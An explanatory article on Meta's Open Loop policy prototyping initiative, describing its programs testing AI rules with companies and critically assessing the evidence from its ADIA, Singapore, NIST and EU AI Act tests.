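# Open Loop's policy prototyping method and how it compares with regulatory sandboxes

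## Open Loop and the idea of testing a rule before it is adopted

Open Loop is an international initiative by Meta that tests rules on artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies. Companies work through a draft or existing rule as if they had to comply with it, then report what they found unclear, unworkable or costly. Open Loop turns their reports into recommendations for lawmakers and regulators. Each test is a separate program with its own country, rule, partners and participants.

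Facebook, as Meta was then called, launched Open Loop publicly in January 2021 with the blog post *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (Facebook, 2021) and presented it as a consortium. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022) likewise describes a program "supported by Meta" that draws on regulators, governments, technology businesses, academics and civil society. The website now calls it "Meta's Open Loop", which is more accurate. Norberto Andrade, who signed the launch post as the company's global policy lead for digital and AI ethics, also co-wrote the first program's report, *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021). In Rise of AI's undated profile *Laura Galindo*, another member of Meta's policy staff describes leading the initiative. Outside partners contribute to individual programs, sometimes a great deal, but Meta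 sponsors all of them, and several of the rules being tested apply to Meta itself.

Open Loop gives lawmakers evidence that is otherwise hard to get, in the form of reports from companies that have tried to apply a text to their own products. According to Open Loop's *How we work*, participants judge how clear the text is, whether it meets its goals, what it costs to comply with and enforce, whom it affects, and what side effects it might have. In return, companies get training, mentoring and access to policymakers. Open Loop's page for American participants, *Generative AI Risk Management*, also offers them the chance to "influence future approaches to (international) AI policy". The people who supply the evidence therefore have a stake in what lawmakers do with it. Their evidence is still useful because they know where a rule causes problems in practice, but their stake is a reason to ask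 who reported each finding and what they had done with the text.

Open Loop's method, policy prototyping, tests a draft or existing rule with the people it would bind, to improve the rule before lawmakers adopt or revise it. Participants work with a version of the law, guideline or framework called the policy prototype, which can be an official draft or a text that Open Loop and its partners write for the purpose. The people and organizations that a rule binds are its norm addressees. For example, if a law requires developers of hiring software to check the software for bias, the norm addressees are the developers, not the job applicants the law is meant to protect.

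In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises firms for a limited time as they develop or test a product, sometimes waiving or relaxing certain rules. Policy prototyping tests the text of a proposed rule rather than a product. Because Open Loop is not a regulator, it cannot exempt participants from existing law.

Policy prototyping and regulatory sandboxes are both forms of experimental governance, which means governing by setting provisional goals and revising them as people learn more. Open Loop took the term from political science for *Towards an Experimental Governance Framework for Emerging Technologies* (Andrade, Anttila and colleagues, 2022), a report it wrote with the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki.

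### Why a rule needs a trial

Before a law passes, legislators debate it, officials consult on it, and an impact assessment may estimate its costs, but hardly anyone tries to comply with it. A company that responds to a consultation comments on a text its lawyers have read, which is different from sitting down with its engineers to carry out a duty such as to "assess the risks" of an AI system.

Lawmakers can experiment, but most of their methods start only once a law is in force. One example from Andrade and colleagues is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire after a set period unless the legislature renews it. Thirty-six American states adopted such clauses between 1976 and 1982, and critics complained that politicians tended to renew the laws regardless of what the evaluations had found. The same report attributes the rarity of experimental lawmaking to decision makers who do not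 know the tools, a lack of political will to follow evidence, and worries about legal certainty and equal treatment. The worry about equal treatment arises because a legal experiment usually puts some people under different rules from their neighbors. A policy prototype mostly avoids that objection because it changes nobody's legal position, but it does not make politicians more willing to follow evidence.

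New technology makes the timing harder because of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early on, regulators can still steer a technology, but they do not know enough about its effects to know where to steer it. By the time the effects are plain, businesses, institutions and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing course is expensive. Andrade and colleagues give the internet as an example. It began as an American defense project, and many people later expected it to spread democratic freedoms. Governments did not foresee how states and other actors would use it to curtail those freedoms, or how much disinformation it would carry, and by the time they saw the problem, the internet was part of daily life.

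Their solution is to treat innovation as a long series of choices that people can still influence, and to produce more information early in the series. Policy prototyping partly does this. The downstream effects of laws are about as hard to predict as those of technologies, and a policy prototype can reveal some of them while the text is still easy to change. For example, two companies may read a definition in opposite ways, or nobody in the supply chain may be able to produce a required document. The other half of the dilemma is not knowing how the technology will affect society, and a dozen companies working through a draft for a few weeks will not learn much about that.

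### From product design to draft law

Prototyping comes from product and industrial design. A designer makes a rough version of a product, watches where people go wrong when they use it, and revises it before anyone pays for the finished version. Software developers adopted short cycles of this kind under the name "agile", and Facebook borrowed their vocabulary when it launched Open Loop, promising "alpha" phases to try out regulatory approaches and "beta" phases to refine them. Governments had begun prototyping policies earlier. The United Kingdom set up Policy Lab in the Cabinet Office in early 2014. Its core team in the first year was equivalent to 2.4 full-time staff, according to Lucy Kimbell, a design researcher at the University of the Arts London. The head of the unit opened a 2015 workshop by having participants model ducks and monkeys in Play-Doh. Policy Lab's *Open Policy 2015*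 (2015) explains that the exercise was meant to show that a prototype makes an idea tangible, lets others discuss and improve it, and can be made by many people together. The British government's toolkit *An introduction to Open Policy Making and design* describes a more practical case, in which Policy Lab worked with the health and the work and pensions departments on helping people with health conditions to stay in work. The project opened with a three-day session for policymakers, data scientists, doctors, employers and jobcentre staff, among others, and the team then adjusted its plan every week as users responded to prototype policies. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has used policy prototyping since 2018, according to Andrade and colleagues.

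Kimbell and Bailey's *Prototyping and the New Spirit of Policymaking* (2017) connects the spread of the practice to a wider change in management, toward flexible and provisional responses to public issues. Hagan's *How to bring a spirit of prototyping into the policymaking process* summarizes it as running more experiments and involving more people when governments make policy. Neither description confines the method to legal texts, and the policy labs mostly worked on services and early ideas. Open Loop applied the method to laws and guidelines, with companies as the users. This changes how to interpret a user's complaint. A kettle is made for the person who uses it, so that person's complaint is nearly always a reason to redesign it. But a safety rule is often meant to benefit people other than the companies that must follow it, so a company's complaint may mean that the rule is badly drafted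 or that it has started to work.

The labs also struggled to get their results into ordinary government. Andrade and colleagues concede that design methods take a lot of time and participation and have tended to stay inside special units, away from everyday policymaking. They see work on draft legislation as a step toward changing that, though several of them were describing their own initiative. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on which public bodies take part.

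### The programs

The table lists Open Loop's programs up to July 2025. "None listed" means Open Loop names no public body as a partner in its public description of the program.

| Period | Place | Rule or guidance under test | Public partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 – March 2021 | Singapore and Asia-Pacific | Guidance on transparent and explainable AI, from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework | Infocomm Media Development Authority; Personal Data Protection Commission |
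| September – November 2020 | Europe | A prototype law requiring risk assessments of AI applications | None listed |
| February – August 2021 | Mexico | A prototype framework on transparent and explainable AI | Inter-American Development Bank, with support from Mexico's transparency and data protection institute |
| 2022–23 | European Union | The 2021 proposal for the AI Act | Two Estonian ministries; Malta Digital Innovation Authority |
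| September 2022 – April 2023 | Brazil | A guide to privacy-enhancing technologies | Data protection authority and the secretariat of the national AI strategy, both as observers |
| September 2022 – April 2023 | Uruguay | A guide to privacy-enhancing technologies | E-government agency; data protection regulator; Inter-American Development Bank |
| January – August 2023 | India | A framework for consulting the people an AI system affects | None listed |
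| From November 2023 | United States | AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | No formal partner; NIST experts contributed |
| From September 2024 | United Kingdom | AI Principles of the Competition and Markets Authority | None listed |
| From July 2025 | India | Digital Personal Data Protection Act and its draft rules | None listed |

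Most of the early programs were small. Ten companies took part in the four-week European program of 2020, according to Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)*. Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping* reports twelve in Asia-Pacific, and its *AI Transparency & Explainability* reports ten in Mexico. The twin programs on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques for using data while exposing less about the people in it, had nine organizations in Brazil and ten in Uruguay. The program on the AI Act was far larger, with over 60 participants from more than 50 companies, according to Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its first part ran in June and July 2022, although the Open Loop home page dates the program's launch to September 2020, before the Act was proposed. Forty companies joined the first phase of the United States program.

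The term "public partner" covers quite different degrees of involvement. Singapore's two regulators worked with Meta on a policy prototype based on Singapore's own guidance, so the bodies that could revise the guidance were present while companies tried it. Open Loop's *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* pages list Uruguay's data protection regulator as a collaborator and Brazil's as only an observer. Open Loop's *Responsible AI Principles through Stakeholder Engagement* names ArtEZ, a Dutch arts university, and The Dialogue, an Indian organization, as partners in the 2023 Indian program. The partner in the United States was the consulting firm Accenture.

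Several of Open Loop's early programs tested texts that it and its partners had written. The European program of 2020 used an invented law, although it resembled the impact assessments that European data protection law already required. Since late 2023 Open Loop has worked with texts issued by public bodies, which makes the findings more directly useful to those bodies, but it lists none of them as formal partners. For example, it describes the British program as a test of the competition authority's principles and does not name the authority as a participant. An authority that did not ask for a test can still learn from it, but it has made no commitment to respond.

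The phrase "before they are enacted", which Facebook used at the launch, fits the AI Act program, because the Act was still a proposal when companies tested it. It fits the later programs less well, because NIST had already published its framework and India had already passed its data protection act, though the detailed rules under that act were still in draft. Open Loop's home page now accurately describes testing "new or existing" policies.

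Speed also matters if the point is to inform a rule while its text can still change, and Open Loop's publication times have varied. It published its first European report about two months after the program ended, and its first report on the AI Act about four months after the testing in mid-2022. The Singapore report took about sixteen months and the Mexican one two years.

### Activity since July 2025

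Much of Open Loop's recent work has consisted of "Sprints", workshops that are lighter than a full program. From June to September 2025 it gathered more than 120 business leaders, lawyers, AI developers and governance experts in six European cities to discuss how to simplify the EU's digital laws. Open Loop published the resulting report after the European Commission released its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to those laws, on 19 November 2025. The report describes the Commission's simplification efforts as necessary but insufficient and recommends deeper reform. Participants described problems and brainstormed solutions but did not apply a draft rule to a product, so the exercise was closer to a consultation than to policy prototyping. Open Loop's sponsor, Meta, was also lobbying the Commission on the same package. In a submission on 14 October, Meta (2025) argued that the volume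 and complexity of EU rules were hurting Europe's competitiveness. The participants may well have agreed with Meta for reasons of their own, but they spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, so outsiders cannot easily check who wanted what.

The data protection commissioner's office of Dubai's international financial centre backed a Sprint in the city on 5 November 2025. The DIFC Innovation Hub's invitation, *Open Loop Sprint* (2025), describes the event as a three-hour policy simulation and the second workshop of the series in Dubai.

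The second Indian program was fuller, a six-month test with over 50 companies that focused on anonymizing data. Open Loop promised a final report for early 2026, but none seems to have appeared. A first program in Japan was due to start in 2026. Open Loop's *Japan* describes a plan to examine how the country's new AI Promotion Act interacts with its data protection law, with priority for biometric data and wearable devices, a market in which Meta sells smart glasses. The timetable is muddled, since it also schedules the final report for early 2026, and there is no sign of that report either.

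Open Loop therefore still appears to be running in late 2026, but with little public activity. Meta's *Privacy progress* page still listed it in August 2026 among the cross-industry initiatives Meta supports, and there is no known announcement of its closure. The latest public results from a full Open Loop program are from the British one, in February 2025.

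## How to design and run a policy prototype

Open Loop lists five steps for running a program, although it introduces them as four: problem analysis, program initiation, prototype design, testing and reporting. Facebook described a different set of four steps when it launched the initiative. That version started with writing the prototype and had a separate step for improving the text after the test. The current list adds planning and recruiting before drafting, and moves the improvements into the final report.

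The 2020 European program is the most detailed example of the procedure, because Andrade and Kontschieder published the prototype law together with its playbook, a practical guide to compliance for participants. The law would have required organizations to carry out an Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA) before using certain automated systems. The program's ten companies were to apply it to their own AI products.

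### Problem analysis

Open Loop starts by asking what stage the rule has reached, what the regulator wants to achieve, and which requirements look unclear, technically unfeasible or costly. The answers go into a theory of change, which in its simplest form describes the rule, the behavior it should bring about, and the result that should follow from that behavior. The theory is easiest to write backward, starting from the result and asking what has to happen first. For example, a law might require developers of hiring software to check for bias (the rule). Developers should then find and fix biased models (the behavior), and employers should reject fewer applicants unfairly (the result). A short test with companies can show a lot about whether the rule leads to the behavior, but it can rarely show whether the behavior leads to the result.

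Under the ADIA law, companies were to identify the risks their system posed to people's rights and freedoms, judge how serious those risks were, find ways to reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The intended behavior was an effective risk assessment, and the intended result was that companies would become aware of the risks and find ways to mitigate them. Because this result concerned only the companies, the program could achieve it without making anyone else safer.

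Open Loop does not specify who carries out the analysis, but it comes before the partners join, so in practice much of it is left to the organizer. In 2020, after the European Commission proposed that regulators or outside auditors check high-risk AI systems before companies deploy them in the EU, Facebook responded that companies should assess their own systems and consult a regulator only about high risks they could not reduce. It then sponsored a test of that idea. The questions are also one-sided. They cover whether requirements are too demanding for companies or unclear, but not whether they are too weak to achieve their goal. A lawmaker who uses the procedure should add that question.

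### Building the consortium

Open Loop's ideal consortium has four groups. Policymakers guide the program and vet its outcomes, academics and think tanks supply expertise, civil society organizations represent the consumers and citizens the technology affects, and companies try the prototype on real products. Open Loop doesn't specify a document for this step, but it would help to write down who can change the prototype and who can object to a finding, because "vetting outcomes" could mean anything from correcting errors to removing an embarrassing result.

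Only companies test the policy, so other groups depend on being consulted at the right moments. LGBT Tech, a civil society group, sat in the expert group for the first phase of the United States program, according to *LGBT Tech's Role in the Open Loop US Program* (Ithier, 2024). Members of an expert group can point out harms that companies overlook, but in that role they comment on a rule rather than try to follow it or live with its effects.

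No regulator helped to write the ADIA prototype. Facebook and the consulting firm Considerati designed the program, and EU and national officials attended the closing workshop to hear the preliminary findings. Article 4.5 told companies to consult the supervisory authority if they could not reduce a high risk, but the program included no authority for them to consult, so this step could not be tested. Andrade and Kontschieder recommend that regulators join future programs to test enforcement.

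### Writing the prototype, the playbook and the test framework

The consortium now writes the policy prototype, the playbook, and a test framework that sets out how to assess whether the prototype meets its goals.

The ADIA prototype looked like a real statute, with 21 explanatory recitals and five articles. The key duty was in article 4.2. If a system was likely to pose a high risk to rights and freedoms, "the user shall carry out an automated decision impact assessment prior to the deployment". "User" here means the organization that deploys the system, such as a bank, rather than the bank's customers. Article 4.3 listed three situations that always required an assessment:

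- potential unfair bias or discrimination
- potential loss of control or agency, for example through psychological manipulation
- large-scale use that might affect communities or society as a whole

Article 4.4 required a company to at least describe its system in detail, assess the quality, integrity and representativeness of the training data, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures it would take to address those risks.

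The playbook turned this into a ten-step process. It defined risk as the probability of a disruptive event multiplied by its severity, and supplied a list of values that AI can affect, a taxonomy of harms and examples of mitigating measures. A company could stop after step six if it only wanted to find out whether it needed a full assessment.

The program tested whether companies understood the law, whether the law achieved its goal, and what it cost. It measured success by the four tasks in the theory of change, but the law did not match them. It never explicitly required companies to judge how serious each risk was or to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, and most companies did neither. Andrade and Kontschieder concede that they therefore gathered too little information on whether companies could judge severity. Checking the draft line by line against the theory of change before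 the program began could have revealed the mismatch.

### Testing

In the first week of the ADIA test, companies read the law and answered questions about its key terms. In the second they carried out the assessment, and in the third they commented on how clear and useful the requirements were. They received the playbook only in the fourth week, and then reported what they would now do differently. Throughout the test, they regularly answered questions in a smartphone app, in formats ranging from multiple choice to video and flowcharts. Market researchers call this method mobile ethnography and use it to record people's experience of a product as they use it. Here, it lets companies report problems when they meet them, rather than trying to remember them at a workshop a month later.

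Each company's main output was a completed template with a section for each of the four requirements in article 4.4. Feedzai, for example, assessed software that estimates the risk of fraud when someone applies for a bank account. It identified the risks that the software would cause economic harm to honest applicants by wrongly flagging them, and that it would do this more often to some groups than others. Its measures included monthly bias audits and choosing between models on fairness as well as accuracy. The organizers asked only for a shortened, simulated assessment without full documentation. Two companies, Unbabel and Reface, took part only in the first week.

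Open Loop now measures five things, starting with **clarity**. The ADIA results are a good reason not to rely on asking people whether a text is clear. Companies answered that it was, but only half were confident that they could carry out its requirements. Specific questions revealed more:

- Allegro.ai supplies infrastructure on which other companies build AI, and could not find itself among the law's "developers" and "users".
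- The law covered any system that "facilitates" human decisions, and one company pointed out that this could include software that draws charts.
- Unbabel measured "large scale" by the number of words its translation models process, while Irida Labs thought of the number of people passing a camera.
- NAIX noted that it is hard to judge whether data are representative before deployment, when nobody knows the true population.

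A few companies are enough to produce these useful findings. If two companies interpret "large scale" differently in good faith, the definition is ambiguous, regardless of how a larger sample of companies would interpret it.

**Effectiveness** means whether following the prototype achieves the goals in the theory of change. All the companies identified some risks, but these were mostly what Andrade and Kontschieder call functional risks, such as biased data or poor model performance. They found far fewer structural risks, which concern a system's wider effects on people and society. The playbook helped them identify these. Evo, which makes software that sets prices, realized that its product might affect shoppers' autonomy, and RiAtlas saw that insurers might use its patient-monitoring results to personalize policies. After reading the playbook, all the companies said they would change their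 assessments. The table shows the share of companies that had already taken each of the playbook's steps when they had only the law to follow.

| Step in the playbook | Done without the playbook |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system | 100% |
| 2. Assess how automation changes the existing situation | 80% |
| 3. Find the root cause of the change | 60% |
| 4. Determine the impact on stakeholders and related values | 100% |
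| 5. Look for tensions between values | 60% |
| 6. Estimate the probability of a negative impact | 60% |
| 7. Identify possible changes and mitigating measures | 60% |
| 8. Assess the consequences of those measures | 40% |
| 9. Decide which measures to implement | 60% |
| 10. Implement and document them | 80% |

The exact figures should be given little weight because they are all multiples of 20, which fits five respondents better than the eight companies still taking part. More companies reported implementing measures than deciding which ones to implement, so some probably interpreted the steps loosely. Still, Evo's experience supports the main result. The law's recitals already mentioned price discrimination and loss of personal autonomy, yet the company saw the risk to autonomy only once it had the playbook.

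Holding back the playbook was a good design choice because regulators often publish guidance after a law takes effect, and because it allowed the same companies to be compared before and after they received it. But by the fourth week the companies had also been thinking about their risks for three weeks, which may explain some of the improvement. Giving half of them the playbook from the start would have helped to separate its effect from the effect of that extra time, although with so few companies the estimate would have been rough. The companies also only described what they would change and did not redo the assessment.

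The companies' most common estimate was 5 to 50 hours per assessment. All of them would involve both legal and technical staff, and some would need outside counsel. The range is too wide to be much use for budgeting, and the companies were imagining a full assessment after doing a short one. Andrade and Kontschieder themselves write that a comprehensive risk assessment can take from three months to over a year. They presumably mean elapsed time rather than hours of work, but this suggests that a five-hour assessment would be fairly thin. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to fix any problems the assessment finds. The report fairly concludes that there was no concrete evidence of an excessive burden, but that doesn't show the burden would be acceptable.

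The last two measures are the **effect on different groups** and **unintended consequences**. The 2020 program treated both as part of cost and produced little evidence on either. The effect on different groups means who benefits and who bears the burden, for instance a startup compared with a multinational, or a bank compared with the people it turns away. All the ADIA participants were startups or growing young companies, and the bank's applicants had no part in the test. An unintended consequence might be that a company withdraws a useful product rather than assess it. Andrade and Kontschieder report no significant unforeseen effects that would add to costs, but four weeks of simulated compliance with no enforcement were unlikely to reveal any.

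### Reporting

In the final step, the organizers write up the results and add recommendations. Andrade and Kontschieder also amended the law. Some companies had taken the three situations in article 4.3 for a complete list, so the new version calls them examples. It drops the term "unfair bias", which could refer to statistics, machine learning or everyday prejudice. It also requires companies to determine how significant each risk is, explain why their measures are adequate, and assess whether using the system is legitimate and necessary. These amendments are probably the most useful part of the report for someone drafting a law, because each one responds to a problem that came up in the test or to a participant's suggestion. The program ended there, so nobody tested the amended version, although Facebook had promised to refine rules through repeated trials.

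The report's broader recommendations vary in how well the test supports them. It advises lawmakers to publish detailed guidance together with a law and to define the different actors in AI development more carefully, and the companies' experience with the playbook supports both. It also recommends combining the new assessment with the data protection impact assessments that European law already requires. More than half the companies had experience with risk assessments, mainly of that kind, and several could reuse the work.

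The first recommendation, that lawmakers "focus on procedure instead of prescription", has much less evidence behind it. Under this approach, companies would work out the risks of each system for themselves rather than consult a fixed list of high-risk sectors and uses. The program tested only the procedure, so it cannot show that the procedure works better than a list. Companies overlooked most structural risks until the playbook set out values and harms in detail, which could, if anything, support a more prescriptive law. Facebook had also argued for the procedural approach before the test began. Readers of such a report should check each recommendation against what the participants tried.

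### Starting from an existing text

When a public body has already written the text, the organizers select which parts to test and put them in a form that companies can use in the time available, rather than choosing the policy goal and drafting the duties themselves. The obvious recipient for their recommendations is the public body, because it can revise the text.

*AI Transparency & Explainability* (Andrade, 2022) describes how the organizers of the Singapore program condensed the two regulators' voluntary Model AI Governance Framework and its companion guide into a policy prototype on explaining AI decisions. The Infocomm Media Development Authority attended the main sessions, contributed at each phase and explained what it wanted the guidance to achieve. Most of the twelve participants came through a startup accelerator partnership between the authority and Meta. The "companies" also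 included a polytechnic and Meta itself, which tested the guidance on a Facebook feature that lets people prioritize posts from chosen friends and Pages.

Since a good explanation depends on who needs it, each participant first defined two scenarios by audience, context, purpose and content. A company might explain a recommendation to a consumer who has complained, or a model's accuracy to a regulator during an investigation. Participants then chose technical methods for producing the explanation, with help from AI specialists, and finally designed how to present it. The organizers asked them, ideally, to try the result on members of the intended audience, who were less involved in the ADIA program. However, most companies that read government guidance have no specialists to help them, so a test with this much support may make the guidance look easier to follow than it is.

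The participants found the text clear but doubted that they could put it into practice, and one said it "lacks the details to fully put its guidance into practice". They asked the regulators to map the guidance onto the stages of developing an AI product, such as training, testing and validation, so that engineers would know what to do at each one. The same gap between understanding and doing appeared in the ADIA program, but here it could also have arisen because the participants had a condensed version of the guidance. Some of the missing detail may have been in the full documents. The companion guide, for instance, contains many industry examples. Organizers who shorten a text should check each complaint against the original before passing it on.

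The Singapore criteria were clarity, effectiveness and "actionability", meaning whether the text gives companies the means to carry it out. Cost was not a criterion, yet the first recommendation is to develop better ways of estimating what explanations cost and what they are worth to a company. That recommendation is reasonable, but the program could have begun to measure both itself. In a foreword, Yeong Zee Kin, an official of both regulators, welcomed the idea of pairing the guidance with design examples but did not commit the regulators to changing the text.

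The United States program started from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the American standards institute NIST. Companies are free to ignore such guidance, so the program tests whether it is useful enough to adopt more than whether companies can comply with it. Open Loop limited the first phase, which ran from January to April 2024, to two topics of particular interest to NIST. These were red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and reducing the risks of AI-generated content. In a later part of the program, companies analyzed NIST's draft profile on generative AI and started to put it into practice.

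In the November 2024 report on that work, companies asked NIST to define the actors in the AI value chain and their roles and responsibilities. A company that builds a product on another company's model needs to know which of them should test for which risks. Allegro.ai had much the same problem with the ADIA law four years earlier, on a different continent, which makes it more likely that the problem is real and not specific to one draft. The companies also asked for international standards flexible enough to let them decide according to how they use generative AI. That request deserves more caution. NIST can define the missing roles, but how much discretion companies should have is a policy choice, and most companies would ask for more whatever the text said.

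## Judging the evidence from the test of the EU AI Act

The AI Act program is a good case for learning how to judge a prototyping result, because the report on its first part discloses most of what a reader needs to challenge its findings. The Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. Andrade and Zarra, both on Meta's AI policy staff, wanted to know whether companies found those duties understandable, technically feasible and likely to achieve their purpose.

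### What the companies did

The policy prototype consisted of extracts from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, covering definitions (Article 3), risk management (9), data (10), technical documentation (11), transparency (13) and human oversight (14). Over three weeks in June and July 2022, 62 people from 53 companies read the extracts on a closed online forum and answered multiple-choice and open questions, while moderators asked for clarification. The forum collected 2,966 posts, about 48 per person, but this count overstates the amount of discussion because it includes every multiple-choice answer.

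Of the 53 companies, 42 had fewer than 50 employees and four had more than 250. Most participants had technical jobs, often combined with running the company, and about half had little or no experience of complying with digital regulation. They were well qualified to judge whether a data set can be "free of errors" and less qualified to say how a court would interpret that phrase, although two law firms also took part.

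| Article | Question or statement | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Which roles in the Act apply to you? | 49 | 23 chose only "provider"; 9 chose "provider" and "user" |
| 3 | There is always a clear distinction between a user and a provider | 48 | 45% disagreed |
| 3 | I could describe my system's intended purpose | 48 | 77% agreed |
| 9 | I won't assess risk if my system is not classified as high-risk | 45 | Most disagreed |
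| 10 | Which data requirements are feasible? | 53 | "Relevant" and "representative" did best; "free of errors" and "complete" seemed unfeasible |
| 11 | I understand how much detail I must give about my system's development | 40 | About half agreed |
| 13 | How confident are you that users could interpret your system's output? | 37 | Most were at least somewhat confident |
| 14 | How much technical skill does oversight take? | 36 | Average or above |

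Andrade and Zarra conclude that most participants found the provisions clear and feasible. This fairly summarizes what participants said, but how much their opinions prove depends on the question.

### What the answers establish

The finding on data holds up best, because a reader can check the arguments for it without knowing how many companies agreed with them. Evo, the pricing software company that also took part in the 2020 program, commented that nobody will ever find a data set that is complete and free of errors. Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, pointed out that even a complete data set stops being adequate when a company uses the system in a new context. Andrade and Zarra go further, writing that the absolute wording would make it "de facto impossible" to provide high-risk AI in Europe. That follows only if regulators enforce the words literally. A recital in the same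 draft tied the requirement to the system's intended purpose, but the question listed only the adjectives.

The 45% figure is harder to interpret. Because the statement said "always", a single exception was reason enough to disagree, and respondents could have had two different kinds in mind. A company may provide one system and use another, which the law can handle. But a hospital may also retrain a supplier's model on its own patients' data, which makes it hard to say who should be responsible for the result. Only the hospital's case suggests a problem with the draft, and the percentage combines both.

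Several participants did raise the hospital's case in writing. However, the organizers left Article 28 of the draft out of the test, and that article already made a user a provider if it substantially modified a high-risk system or changed its intended purpose. Some of the gap that participants found may therefore come from the choice of extracts. In the report's summary, "most participants" are also said to have argued that the roles are not mutually exclusive, but 45% is not a majority.

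Getting people to apply the definitions produced better evidence than asking for their opinions about them. In one scenario, an online retailer hires a consulting firm to build a model that selects job candidates. The firm trains it with an open-source framework on data from a marketing company, and the model turns out to be biased against women. Participants discussing who was liable called the retailer both a "user" and a "provider", a detail that Andrade and Zarra mention only in an endnote. The confusion is understandable, because the draft's definition of a provider included anyone who "has an AI system developed" to put into service under their own name. That could easily describe the retailer, though the report labels it the user. So the definitions were less clear than most respondents believed. Nobody checked whether the companies had identified their own roles correctly, so the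 49 answers to that question measure confidence more than understanding.

The 77% figure is also weak because it relies on self-assessment. Andrade and Zarra take it to mean that "there is little doubt" providers will be able to describe their system's intended purpose. They could have asked for the descriptions and shown them to a regulator. Early in the report, they also say that it "tested whether participants were able to draw up" technical documentation, but they only asked participants whether they thought they could.

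Specific complaints about the documentation are still useful. For AI that is a component of a product, the draft asked for illustrations of external features and "internal layout". The language company Translated could not work out what that meant for software that displays a ranking on a dashboard. The VR Hive, a virtual reality company, expected trouble with pre-trained models. A company that builds on another firm's model may not know how that firm trained it, and it would be hard to tell which company had to prepare the documentation.

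Most respondents rejected the idea that they would skip a risk assessment if the law did not demand one, but that answer was easy to give and sounded responsible. Most of the companies either had no dedicated system for managing AI risk or were still developing one. This is better evidence of what they do when nobody requires it, and it is easier to believe because it is less flattering. Asked for examples of foreseeable risks, they mostly named causes, such as biased data, and paid less attention to the possible effects on people. The companies in the ADIA program did much the same.

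Andrade and Zarra also conclude that it is "a bridge too far" to expect providers to foresee all the risks of misuse, but the only misuse the draft required them to consider was "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Participants considered a face-matching app that was meant for the police but that investors and clients used on dates and at parties. The common opinion was that the developer could have foreseen this. That answer is also weak evidence, since the scenario had already told participants about the misuse.

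Participants repeatedly asked for guidance, templates and metrics. Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025), working outside the program, found a similar need when they interviewed experts for *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*. They recommended standards, tools and processes to bring legal and technical practice closer together. The Act left out some of this detail by design. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the law as a "legal exoskeleton" around a softer interior of technical standards, and those standards did not exist in 2022. The Commission has still not adopted the sector-specific ones, as Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*. They also argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because it lets developers, auditors and regulators work out what an abstract requirement should mean in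 practice.

Andrade and Zarra suggest instead that the draft may have been too prescriptive, but the evidence for this is thin. A looser law might help a company that does not know how much detail to give, but so might a template, which is what participants asked for. The looser law was closer to what Facebook had wanted since 2020.

### Who took part and what they stood to gain

Most participants joined by personal invitation, although the organizers also accepted applications. They looked for companies operating in the EU market whose AI products might fall under the Act. The sample did not include patients, job applicants, or the hospitals and employers that buy AI. So when the forum discussed how much a doctor or judge needs to understand about an AI system, developers answered on their behalf. The common view was that operators should need little or no technical skill. Developers would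 naturally prefer that, and one of them, Voxist, worried that expecting users to understand the design "would seriously limit the commercialization".

Five of the companies described their business as AI governance, and a demanding law brings such companies customers, so they may not have wanted a weaker one. One of them, Credo AI, provided many of the report's quotations and called for "much greater specificity" about which risks companies must assess. The sample is therefore biased in more than one direction, which makes the bias harder to correct for.

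In return for their time, participants could attend talks by Meta's AI researchers and by the team behind PyTorch, the machine learning framework that Meta developed. Open Loop also featured them on its website, and the program received publicity in turn. Credo AI's *AI Compliance* describes it as "one of the most comprehensive policy prototyping initiatives worldwide". Selected companies that went on to the second phase were offered advertising credits on Meta's platforms. None of this depended on giving particular answers, and most startups probably cared more about the Act itself. Still, a company that hopes to be selected for the next phase has a reason to be agreeable. A flat fee paid by one of the public partners would have avoided this concern.

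Meta's interest is most visible in the hiring scenario, where the open-source framework comes from "a social technology company" called Goofy. The description fits Meta and PyTorch, so participants were in effect discussing whether a company like the sponsor should be liable for what others build with its free software. Few thought it should. They may well be right, but the report does not mention the resemblance. A partner without a stake in the answer should have written that question.

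Andrade and Zarra also warn that companies facing regulation may give biased answers, citing a 2021 paper on policy prototyping by Gils, Vranckaert and Benichou. They add that participants may misjudge their ability to comply and that the findings may not apply to medium and large firms. However, they also published results that are of little help to anyone lobbying against the Act, including the conclusion that most of what they tested was clear and feasible.

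Outside involvement was also greater than in 2020. Besides the Estonian government and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, the partners and observers thanked in the report include staff of the OECD and the British data protection regulator, several academics, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. Any of them could have publicly objected to a serious distortion. But the report does not record what they reviewed, so the list does not show that they endorsed its findings.

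A later part of the program surveyed end users in the EU about transparency in interactions with AI. According to Open Loop's page on the program, the resulting report proposed notifications designed around users and more information about how AI systems reach decisions. The survey included people the forum had left out, but it covered only transparency, so it cannot show whether the duties on risk and data would protect them.

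Some findings also became firmer as Meta passed them on. In the body of the report, participants were "divided" on whether the European Parliament's softer wording on data quality improved the draft, and some still found it vague. The executive summary says that the wording "is seen as an improvement". *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative*, a post by Andrade and Zarra on Meta's website, says that participants "encourage" it. The post also says they warned against overly detailed rules, but in the report they worried about the workload, and the argument about prescriptiveness came mainly from its authors. Lawmakers are more likely to read the post than the report, so any finding is worth tracing back to the question that produced it.

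### Whether the program changed the Act

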